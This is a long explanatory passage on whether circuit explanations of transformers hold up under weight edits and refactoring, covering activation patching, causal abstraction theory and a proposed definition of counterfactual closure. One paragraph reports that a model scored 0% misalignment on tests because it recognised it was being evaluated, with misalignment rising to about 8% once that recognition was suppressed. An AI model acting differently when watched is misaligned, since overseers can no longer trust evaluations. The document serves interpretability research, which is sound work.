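# Whether circuit explanations of neural networks survive edits and refactoring, and what counterfactual closure requires

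## What a circuit explanation is and what robustness would mean

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering the computation inside it. They usually explain it in terms of circuits, which are small parts of the network that they claim produce particular behaviours. To establish such a claim, they run one network on a chosen set of inputs and disturb its internals to see what changes. But developers fine-tune networks, edit their weights and rewrite them to run faster, and an explanation that was right before such a change may be wrong after it. This matters most to people who want to use a circuit to repair a model, because the repair also changes the network.

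### The network as a graph

Most circuit work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and then passes a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back to it: attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test animal, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If $x_i$ is the stream entering attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer, the layer's update is

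$$x_i \mapsto x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

After the last layer the network converts the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

Each component reads a sum that includes the contributions of all earlier components, so the whole computation can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the routes between them as edges. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their example, now the standard one, is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has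 an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably on a stricter count than a choice between two names.

Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 attention heads that mainly works by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) pass that information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from John. Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Four further classes do related jobs, among them Backup Name Mover Heads, which normally do something else but take over the copying when the regular Name Movers are knocked out.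 The explanation leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues kept them intact in all the main experiments, although they also found that knocking out every MLP after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a circuit does on its own, researchers ablate everything else in the network, removing each component's contribution by overwriting its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on one other input. Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero is a somewhat arbitrary value because later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

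The IOI study used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that had the same grammar as the IOI prompts but three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats one name, so an average over those prompts would still carry the information that a name is duplicated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect. A circuit's score is therefore always relative to the method used to switch off the rest of the model.

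Activation patching, the more general technique, replaces an internal activation during one run with a value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as using two prompts and three forward passes.

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupt prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome".
3. Run the corrupt prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one position with the value saved from the clean run.

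If the output of the third pass moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Researchers then repeat the third pass with activations from other layers and positions to map where the model represents the information.

The experiment can also be run the other way, by pasting corrupt activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that pasting clean values into a corrupt run (denoising) tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupt values into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C fires only if both A and B do. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupt. Now suppose C fires if either A or B does.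 Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect, because the other still activates C.

The OR case is the difficult one for anyone who wants to edit a model. A bypass is a route outside the claimed circuit that can produce the same behaviour, so the two together form an OR gate. A researcher who runs only sufficiency tests on the claimed circuit will see it pass and won't detect the bypass.

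Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result reflects only the difference between the two prompts. On the IOI task, changing the names while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the names. Changing "John and Mary … John" to "Mary and John … Mary" makes John the indirect object instead of Mary but leaves the indirect object in second place, so the experiment traces the indirect object's name but not its position. Patching cannot detect components that respond identically to both prompts, however much the behaviour depends on them.

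### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Here $M$ is the model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference over IOI prompts. $F(C)$ is this average when everything outside $C$ is ablated.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to a model $M$ if the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. For the IOI circuit, $F$ is the average logit difference and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's 3.56. Because $F$ is an average, a circuit can match the model's score while getting individual prompts wrong.

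Completeness asks for the agreement to persist under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small: knock out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, and both should suffer equally. If the model contains a bypass, the circuit collapses when $K$ is removed and the model does not. There are too many subsets to check them all, so the authors sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search that built $K$ head by head to make the score as large as possible found sets with scores up to 3.09, which happens also to be 87% of the original logit difference and here counts against the circuit.

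Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary nodes. For every node $v$ in $C$, there should be some set $K$ of other nodes such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ makes a substantial difference, measured by $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$. Every node in the IOI circuit meets a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference, which is fairly low.

Of the three criteria, completeness comes closest to what robustness would require, and the IOI circuit fails it. High faithfulness is weak evidence that nothing is missing from a circuit. A naive circuit that left out the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it looked no worse than the full circuit by faithfulness, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

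The scores also depend on the prompts used to measure them. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model by mentioning the indirect object twice. For example, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and then John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name higher on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary IOI prompts. The circuit helped to predict this failure, but on these prompts the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary". The original analysis never examined that pattern, so the explanation was already being applied beyond the inputs it was built on.

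### What such an explanation is for

Researchers disagree about whether closing gaps like these is worth the effort. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team now picks problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete test tasks. It changed course partly because it was disappointed with the results of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own work. Another reason was that later components tend to compensate when an earlier one is disturbed (self-repair), which the team thinks prevents causal interventions from giving clean information.

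The motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* did not require a circuit explanation. Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% misalignment on a set of existing tests because it recognized that it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a single direction from its activations to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did this with little understanding of the model's internals. The post still accepts full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", to be judged by what it achieves on tasks.

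Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, made the opposite case at about the same time, as a personal opinion, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants circuits that are truly necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and one of his two main reasons bears directly on robustness. Future systems will probably look very different from present ones, so knowledge that applies only to present ones will expire. Someone who knows why a method works has a better idea of which changes will break it. (His other reason is that understanding makes debugging easier, in the way that a real debugger beats scattering print statements through the code.)

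Gao acknowledges that the field is not close to this goal. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. As evidence of progress, he cites his group's sparse models, trained from scratch to be interpretable, in which about half a dozen attention channels and neurons explain behaviours roughly as complex as IOI. A commenter under the post raised a version of the bypass problem that covers the whole network. The commenter doubted that the goal is reachable even in principle, because to be certain of any answer about a model, one would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer.

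### The claim under examination

Neel Somani, an independent researcher, responded to both camps in his January 2026 essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*. He thinks they talk past each other because the field has never agreed on what would count as success. He proposes debuggability as the goal and breaks it into three stages.

The first stage, localization, is finding the mechanism responsible for a behaviour. In its strong form, this includes searching a bounded set of inputs for counterexamples, in which the behaviour occurs while the mechanism is inactive or the mechanism is active without the behaviour. The second stage, intervention, is modifying the mechanism so that the unwanted behaviour disappears on those inputs and nothing else gets worse on them. The last stage, certification, is proving that some property holds for every input in the set, for example that the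 model never produces a forbidden token. Sampling cannot establish claims about every input, and Somani concludes that the programme needs formal methods, software that either proves a statement or returns a case where it fails.

He requires an abstraction that is correct within its scope and "closed under counterfactuals". He expects formal search to expose any bypass by producing a case where the explanation fails. At that point, he writes, interpretability "becomes robust to patching and refactoring". He cautions that a trained transformer will not decompile into one tidy symbolic program, and that nobody will prove a model harmless on all possible inputs. Nor does he require a debuggable explanation to be unique, since networks are redundant and several circuits may account for the same behaviour.

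The essay lists some components of closure (an interface, a set of inputs, and a set of admissible interventions) but does not formally define it. Causal abstraction theory provides concepts that could be used to write a formal definition. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) limits its verification experiments to declared sets of inputs and, at GPT-2 scale, to a model that Somani modified so that he could verify it.

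"Patching" is also ambiguous in that sentence. In interpretability it means swapping an activation during a single run, which leaves the network itself unchanged. In software it means a permanent fix. Somani most likely means the permanent fix, since he compares the goal to showing that a patch removes a vulnerability from a browser without breaking anything else. In a neural network, a clearer name for this is a weight edit. Both are interventions, but an explanation can predict the effect of every activation swap anyone has tried and still be wrong about a weight edit, because a weight edit applies to every input and can produce activations that no ordinary input would have produced before the edit.

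Taken broadly, robustness could mean surviving any of four changes:

1. Other patched values. The network and the circuit stay the same, and someone repeats the test with zeros in place of averages, or with activations from different prompts. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes work by Hadad and colleagues that proves agreement between circuit and model under perturbed patching values, so far on small models.
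2. Other discovery data. Someone repeats the search for the circuit on a fresh sample of prompts. If a different subgraph comes back, the first one owed something to the accident of the sample.
3. Weight edits. A developer changes the parameters for good, by a targeted edit or by further training.
4. Refactoring. A developer rewrites the network so that it computes the same function, exactly or nearly, by different internal means.

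The first two leave the network unchanged and test whether the explanation describes it accurately. If an explanation fails there, we would learn little from its failure after an edit, because it already described the unedited network poorly.

For the other two, survival needs a careful definition. Reordering the heads within a layer is a mild refactoring that doesn't change what the network computes, because the layer adds the heads' outputs together. One of the IOI circuit's Name Movers is head 9 of layer 9. Swapping it with head 0 makes the explanation's statements about "head 9.9" false but leaves the mechanism unchanged. An explanation survives this only if it comes with a rule for finding its parts again in the rewritten network. A weight edit needs a different standard, because the edit may be meant to destroy the mechanism that the circuit describes. In that case, the explanation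 survives if making the corresponding change to it predicts what the edited network will do.

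## What it means for an abstraction to be closed under counterfactuals

Causal abstraction theory studies when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, and it already contains most of what is needed to define "closed under counterfactuals". The definition below is one possible reconstruction from that theory.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the values of others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ record whether each bulb is lit, and the room is light ($L=1$) if either bulb is lit or daylight comes in. An intervention replaces one or more equations with constants. Removing the first bulb is the intervention $\mathrm{do}(B_1=0)$,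 which sets $B_1$ to 0 regardless of what used to determine it and leaves the equation for $L$ unchanged.

A neural network fits this description exactly, with its activations as the variables and each layer's arithmetic as the equations. Ablation and activation patching are both interventions in this sense. Networks are also unusually convenient for causal analysis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with an economy or the weather.

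The high-level model is a second structural causal model with far fewer variables. For the IOI task, it might have one variable for the repeated name, one for the remaining name and one for the output.

### The commuting condition

Comparing the two models takes two translations. The map $\tau$ turns a complete state of the network, meaning the value of every activation, into a state of the high-level model. The map $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model. Write $N_i(x)$ for the state that the network reaches on input $x$ under intervention $i$. Write $H_{\omega(i)}(x')$ for the state that the high-level model reaches on the translated input $x'$ under the matching intervention. The high-level model is right about this case if

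$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big)=H_{\omega(i)}(x').$$

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the terms of the high-level model, or she can translate first and then intervene on the high-level model. If both routes lead to the same state, the diagram of the two routes commutes. Definitions of abstraction differ mainly in which translations, interventions and inputs they allow.

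Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has a variable $Y_1$ for whether the first pair matches, a variable $Y_2$ for whether the second does, and an output that compares them. Given two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, $Y_1$ is true and $Y_2$ is false, so the answer is False.

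An interchange intervention sets $Y_2$ to the value it would have on another input whose last two shapes match. This changes the algorithm's answer to True. In the network, the researcher copies in the activations aligned with $Y_2$ from a run on that other input, and the network's answer should also change to True. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm's and network's outputs agree.

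### How strict an abstraction has to be

Rubenstein and colleagues work with random inputs, so they compare probability distributions. They call a high-level model an exact transformation of a low-level one if, for every allowed intervention $i$, translating the low-level distribution with $\tau$ gives the high-level model's distribution under $\omega(i)$. They warn against using total cholesterol as a high-level variable, because it is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets that raise the total by the same amount can have opposite effects, so no equation for the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease can be correct for both.

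They also require every high-level intervention to correspond to at least one low-level intervention, and they require $\omega$ to preserve order. If intervention $j$ does everything that $i$ does and possibly more, then $\omega(j)$ must do everything that $\omega(i)$ does and possibly more.

The order condition matters to anyone who makes changes in stages. In one of their examples, the low-level model has $X_1=1$ and a random $X_2$, and the high-level model keeps only the sum of the two. Setting $X_2$ to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 1. Setting $X_1$ to 0 as well corresponds to setting the sum to 0. All the distributions match, but the second change adds to the first in the low-level model and contradicts it in the high-level model, because the sum cannot be fixed at both 1 and 0.

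Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is still far too permissive. Two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if the only intervention allowed on either is doing nothing, each has all its probability on a single input, and, in each direction, $\tau$ maps every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches. With few interventions and few inputs, almost any high-level model can qualify. A circuit study that uses one kind of ablation on prompts from a few templates is exposed to a milder form of this problem.

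Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in steps. A uniform transformation must work for every probability distribution over the low-level inputs, so a convenient choice of distribution can't hide a mismatch. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring a single translation of inputs under which the commuting condition holds for each input and each allowed intervention separately.

A freely chosen $\omega$ can still hide a mismatch. Suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. If we allow only interventions that set $X_1$ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second, the models match perfectly, with the identity as $\tau$ and an $\omega$ that maps "set $X_1$" to "set both".

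A $\tau$-abstraction rules this out by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. Fixing some low-level variables leaves a set of possible low-level states. If $\tau$ maps that set exactly onto the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the matching high-level intervention fixes those variables at those values. If no high-level intervention fits, the low-level one has no counterpart. The map $\tau$ must also reach every high-level state, so that the high-level model contains no possibilities that the low-level model lacks.

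Researchers can still choose a convenient list of interventions for a $\tau$-abstraction, but not for a strong $\tau$-abstraction. For a strong one, the condition must hold for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every high-level intervention must be the counterpart of some low-level one.

Sensible descriptions can fail this standard. Beckers and Halpern describe an object in the earth's gravity by its mass, velocity and height, and at the high level by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so the high-level intervention derived from it is "do nothing", even though changing the mass normally changes both energies. The description works if the only allowed interventions set all three quantities at once or none of them. In another example, the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half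 and in the left half of a grid. The two halves overlap, so a researcher can only set both counts together. The same problem probably arises wherever two variables of an explanation share activations.

A constructive abstraction is a strong $\tau$-abstraction in which each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables, and $\tau$ determines its value from that group alone. Some low-level variables may be left over, with no high-level meaning. Geiger and colleagues use this form for neural networks, but allow $\tau$ to be undefined for some values. They show that every alignment of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of others into single variables, and treating different values as the same.

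Merging a variable's values can make an explanation more accurate about counterfactuals. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosophical example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one, which is false. A variable that records only whether the target is red merges the two shades and gives the right contrast, between red targets and all others.

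### Interventions that rewrite a mechanism

Beckers and Halpern consider only interventions that set variables to constants. But a weight edit changes the function a component computes, so the component's output still varies with the input. Geiger and colleagues call setting a variable to a constant a hard intervention and replacing its function a soft one. They also define a more general operation, the interventional, which takes the old function and returns a new one. One of their examples fixes one digit of a number and leaves the others as the old function computed them.

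Interpretability researchers need this generality because they often find a concept spread across many neurons, as a direction in activation space. To change only that concept, they have to preserve whatever else those neurons were computing.

Geiger and colleagues single out collections of these operations whose members combine the way hard interventions do. Operations with different targets can be applied in any order, and when two have the same target, the later one replaces the earlier one. Soft interventions on single variables always combine this way, but an operation that flips a bit does not, because applying it a second time undoes the first.

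Editing the weights of a network component is equivalent to overwriting its output separately for each input. Suppose a developer edits the weights of a component $E$, and the edited component outputs $e(x)$ on input $x$. Every other component still computes the same function as before, so running the edited network on $x$ gives the same result as running the original network on $x$ with the output of $E$ overwritten by $e(x)$. A high-level model that correctly predicts the results of these overwrites for every input therefore also correctly predicts the results of the edit.

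Existing tests rarely cover all the relevant counterfactuals, because interchange interventions insert only values that some input produces in the unedited network, but an edit can produce other values. In a transformer, the same weights also act at every token position, so one weight edit amounts to overwriting activations at many positions at once.

### A definition of counterfactual closure

These pieces suggest a definition in which whoever proposes an explanation declares four things.

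1. The domain: a set $D$ of inputs.
2. The interface: the high-level model, and the alignment map that connects its variables to groups of activations. The interface also settles which variables to compare after a run (perhaps only the output). The alignment determines both $\tau$ and $\omega$, so nobody can choose a counterpart for each intervention after seeing the result.
3. The admissible interventions: a set $I$ of internal changes to the network, each with a counterpart under $\omega$. The set contains doing nothing, and if it contains two interventions, it also contains the result of applying one after the other.
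4. The tolerance: a distance $d$ between high-level states, and the largest distance $\varepsilon$ that still counts as agreement.

The explanation is counterfactually closed if

$$d\Big(\tau\big(N_i(x)\big),\,H_{\omega(i)}(x')\Big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in D\text{ and every }i\in I.$$

When $\varepsilon=0$, this is the commuting condition. Since doing nothing is one of the admissible interventions, the high-level model must also get the network's ordinary behaviour right. A serious weakness of the definition is that it doesn't limit how complicated the alignment map can be, and an unrestricted map can make agreement almost automatic.

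The tolerance applies to the worst case. Geiger and colleagues allow a looser standard, in which the researcher chooses a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic, such as the mean, to summarize the errors. In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two numbers and the high-level comparison uses only their last digits. The error is 10 for the 45 of 100 last-digit combinations that produce a carry and zero for the other 55, so the expected error is 4.5, although no single sum is off by that amount.

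Interchange-intervention accuracy is also an average, so it can be 95% even when one intervention fails on every input. That intervention may be the change a developer wants to make. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues to take the maximum error over interventions, which is closer to what a developer needs.

The rule about combinations is needed because edits accumulate. A developer who adds a second fix to a model normally leaves the first in place, and an explanation that is right about each fix alone may be wrong about both together. Damage to a network can also have effects that appear only when a particular combination of parts is damaged, as in the completeness test of the IOI circuit.

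If each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit can be either intact or ablated, closure has to hold for $2^{26}$ combinations, about 67 million, on every prompt in the domain. Testing all of them by running the model is impractical, so a claim of closure needs either a proof or a much smaller admissible set.

### Two units that do the same job

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much more closure requires than faithfulness. The input $x$ is 0 or 1. Two hidden units copy it, so $h_1=h_2=x$. The output $y$ is 1 if $h_1+h_2 \ge 1$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone claims that the circuit is $\{h_1\}$ and proposes the high-level model "$A$ copies the input and $y=A$", with $A$ read from $h_1$.

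This circuit passes the usual faithfulness test because the network with $h_2$ zero-ablated still outputs 0 on input 0 and 1 on input 1, as the original does. But if we leave $h_2$ intact and set $h_1$ to 0 at $x=1$, $h_2$ is still on, so $y$ stays at 1, while the high-level model predicts 0. The faithfulness test doesn't detect this mismatch because ablating $h_2$ removes the path that bypasses $h_1$.

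Interchange interventions do reveal the error. With two inputs to run the network on and two to take the new value of $h_1$ from, there are four cases. The high-level model is right in three of them, an accuracy of 75%.

The explanation holds for joint interventions if we align $A$ with both units, so that $(0,0)$ stands for $A=0$ and $(1,1)$ for $A=1$. Overwriting both units together then has the predicted effect in all four cases, which raises the accuracy to 100%.

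| Intervention at $x=1$ | State $(h_1,h_2)$ | Output of the network | Prediction with $A$ read from $h_1$ | Prediction with $A$ read from both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $h_1$ to 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | No counterpart |
| Set both to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The setting $(0,1)$ has no high-level counterpart. In their construction for interchange interventions, Geiger and colleagues give a meaning only to values that some input produces, and no input produces $(0,1)$. They also translate an intervention only if it sets a whole group of variables, which excludes overwriting $h_1$ alone. Beckers and Halpern describe the same problem in a model of an election that sorts 99 voters into three groups, where they see no clear high-level counterpart for forcing voter 3 to vote in favour.

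An explanation with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy can therefore fail to cover an edit as simple as deleting one unit. Under the rule about combinations, a researcher who allows joint settings and then adds "set $h_1$ to 0" must also allow setting both units to 1 and then $h_1$ to 0, which produces $(0,1)$, a state the explanation does not cover.

She can allow only joint settings and state that the explanation doesn't cover edits to one unit. Or she can extend the alignment so that $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ both count as $A=1$. The high-level model is then exactly right for every setting of the units, but $A$ now means "at least one unit is on". This is a different explanation from the one she began with, because it includes the bypass.

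Testing the units one at a time would support an even worse explanation. Zeroing $h_1$ alone never changes the output, and neither does zeroing $h_2$ alone. A high-level model in which the hidden units have no influence on the output passes both tests on both inputs. It fails only when someone zeroes the two together. (Real networks add the further difficulty of self-repair.)

### Whether counterfactuals ask for more than interventions

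All the conditions so far concern interventions, but the phrase "closed under counterfactuals" refers to something that theorists of causality treat as distinct. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, use a three-layer hierarchy that goes back to Judea Pearl. Observational quantities describe what happens when nobody intervenes, interventional quantities describe what happens across a population when someone does, and counterfactual quantities describe what would have happened to the same individual under different interventions.

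Agreement on one layer of the causal hierarchy doesn't guarantee agreement on the next. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, patients can take two doses of a cancer drug. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and the drug helps only wealthy patients. Of the patients who take both doses, 85.3% recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50% would. A high-level model that merges the doses into one treatment variable and drops wealth can match every observational figure and still give a recovery rate of 85.3% when everyone is forced to take both doses. Xia and Bareinboim therefore define agreement separately for each quantity, and count a high-level model as an abstraction only for the quantities on which it agrees with the low-level model.

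Similarly, a high-level model can match a network under interventions but not under counterfactuals if researchers compare only average outputs. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network outputs $x$ when an internal unit $h$ is 0 and $1-x$ when $h$ is 1. The high-level model outputs $x$ regardless of $h$. Both models then have an average output of $1/2$ under either setting of $h$. On any single input, though, changing $h$ flips the network's output but not the high-level model's.

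This gap cannot arise if the two models agree on each input separately. A deterministic network has no hidden source of variation beyond its input, so a researcher can find out what it would have done on a given prompt with one head switched off by running the same prompt again with that head off.

Xia and Bareinboim calculate a counterfactual probability by going through the possible background conditions, working out what every relevant intervention would produce under each one, and adding up the probabilities of the conditions that give the specified results. For a network, the background condition is the input. If the network and the high-level model agree for every input and every intervention, the same inputs count in both calculations, so the totals are equal.

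In a deterministic network, an abstraction that agrees with the network under interventions on each individual input also agrees with it on counterfactuals. The uniform transformations of Beckers and Halpern guarantee this input-by-input agreement for the interventions they allow, whereas Rubenstein and colleagues compare distributions and leave counterfactual reasoning to future work. Counterfactual agreement is a much stronger requirement than agreement on average, and a circuit's faithfulness score is usually an average over prompts. The argument also holds when a language model samples its next token at random, because a researcher can record the random numbers and treat them as part of the input.

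*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) fits a wide range of these notions, including counterfactual abstraction, into one mathematical scheme. It treats interventions as a special case of queries, the questions people use a model to answer. Translating to the high level and then evaluating the high-level query must give the same result as evaluating the low-level query and then translating. By the input-by-input argument, counterfactual queries on a deterministic network need no separate test once every input and intervention has passed.

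Their scheme also separates two directions of translation. A downward abstraction maps high-level queries to low-level ones, which helps someone who wants to change $A$ know which activations to overwrite. An upward abstraction maps concrete changes in the low-level model to high-level ones. Robustness to edits depends mostly on the upward direction, because the developer has already changed the network and wants to know what the change means.

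Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter requirement, that each mechanism in the high-level model match a particular arrangement of low-level components. The models then correspond part by part as well as in their answers to queries. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this requirement.

"Closure" has other meanings in neighbouring fields. Researchers who study emergence call a large-scale description informationally closed if knowing the small-scale details would not improve predictions of its future. They call it causally closed, roughly, if controlling those details would give no extra control over that future. A description can be informationally closed and still completely fail to predict the effect of an edit. In the two-unit network, $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly on ordinary runs and $h_2$ adds no information, but a model built on $h_1$ alone is wrong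 when someone sets $h_1$ to 0 at $x=1$.

### Two inputs that are always equal

A puzzle that researchers have debated online suggests that a high-level model can pass every admissible test on a narrow domain and still misdescribe the mechanism. In the puzzle, a model has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. It copies $X_1$ to an intermediate variable and from there to the output, which $X_2$ does not affect. The domain contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The proposed high-level model is a chain of three variables, in which the second copies the first and the third copies the second.

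Reading the start of the chain from $X_1$ is correct, but reading it from $X_2$ also passes. The chain that reads from $X_2$ predicts the output on both inputs, and if a researcher overwrites the intermediate variable with either value, the output follows it in both models. Yet this explanation identifies the wrong input variable as the cause. The mistake shows on the input $(1,0)$, where the chain predicts 0 and the true output is 1.

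One reply was to limit the explanation explicitly to inputs where $X_1=X_2$. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on inputs constructed to break them, so it seems reasonable to accept explanations with a restricted scope. The puzzle's author agreed that the condition would make the explanation's predictions correct, but did not think it would make the chain a good explanation of the mechanism, even on those two inputs.

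Another commenter argued that the difficulty is unavoidable. For any finite domain, one can construct another underlying model that behaves identically on that domain but differently on one extra input, so a causal model always depends on assumptions about its inputs. The author accepted this too and found it unsurprising, but insisted that the puzzle is more about the mechanism being misdescribed than about the failure to generalize. The author also doubts that the problem has an easy fix.

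The reconstructed definition shows what allows the wrong reading, though it doesn't solve the puzzle. Nothing in the declared domain or the admissible set gives the two inputs different values. Setting $X_2$ to 0 while $X_1$ stays at 1 would expose the mistake, but that would enlarge the domain. The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ were also equal on every ordinary input, but a researcher could separate them by overwriting one, without changing the domain.

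If a developer trusted the wrong reading and wanted to stop the output from following the input, they would cut the connection from $X_2$, but the cut would not affect the output.

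## Why agreement under intervention can be too easy to obtain

The wrong reading of the two equal inputs passed every test because the domain was too narrow to expose it. A wrong explanation can also pass on a wide domain if the researcher has enough freedom in choosing the alignment map. Researchers now often train the map to make the network agree with the high-level model, then report the agreement as evidence for that model. This evidence is weaker the more wrong explanations the same training could have made fit.

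### Distributed alignment search

Early tests of causal abstraction on neural networks assumed that each high-level variable had its own group of neurons, and they required a brute-force search through the possible groups. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to remove both limits.

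They explain it with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,$$

and it answers True if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. The obvious high-level model copies the inputs into variables $V_1$ and $V_2$ and answers True if both are 1. Suppose we read $V_1$ from $h_1$ and $V_2$ from $h_2$. Take the base input $(0,1)$ and give $V_1$ the value it has on the source input $(1,1)$. The high-level model now answers True. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is False. The explanation fails even though the network makes no mistakes on the task.

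But the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the new coordinates equal $x_1$ and $x_2$, and swapping the first coordinate gives the same activations as the input $(1,1)$. The network then answers True, as the high-level model predicted. That model was fine, and the mistake was looking for its variables in single neurons.

DAS searches for a suitable rotation automatically.

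1. The researcher writes down the high-level model, picks a layer and decides how many dimensions of that layer each variable will get.
2. The network runs on a base input and a source input. A rotation matrix converts both sets of activations to new coordinates.
3. The variable's coordinates in the base run take their values from the source run. The inverse rotation converts the result back, and the network finishes the base run from there.
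4. The high-level model makes the same swap, and its answer serves as the label. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network more likely to give that answer. The network's own weights don't change.
5. After training on many such pairs, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on new ones.

If the variable gets one dimension, with direction $r$ (a vector of length 1), the swap turns the base activation $h_b$ into

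$$h'=h_b+\langle r,\,h_s-h_b\rangle\,r,$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. The angle brackets measure how far the two runs differ along $r$, and the swap moves the base activation by that amount along the same direction.

Geiger and colleagues found a rotation with 100% accuracy for a network trained on hierarchical equality. They also reached 100% on a language task in which two sentences differ by one word and the model decides whether the first entails the second. The high-level variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the subspace for this variable split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which the perfect score alone could not show.

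### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit alignment maps to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that causal abstraction becomes uninformative without some restriction on these maps. Their theorem allows the map to be any invertible function of each layer's activations. It covers interchange interventions and rests on five assumptions.

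1. The set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text and of digital images.
2. Every layer is input-injective, meaning that different inputs always give different activations, so each layer keeps all the information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely have this property, if we ignore rounding.
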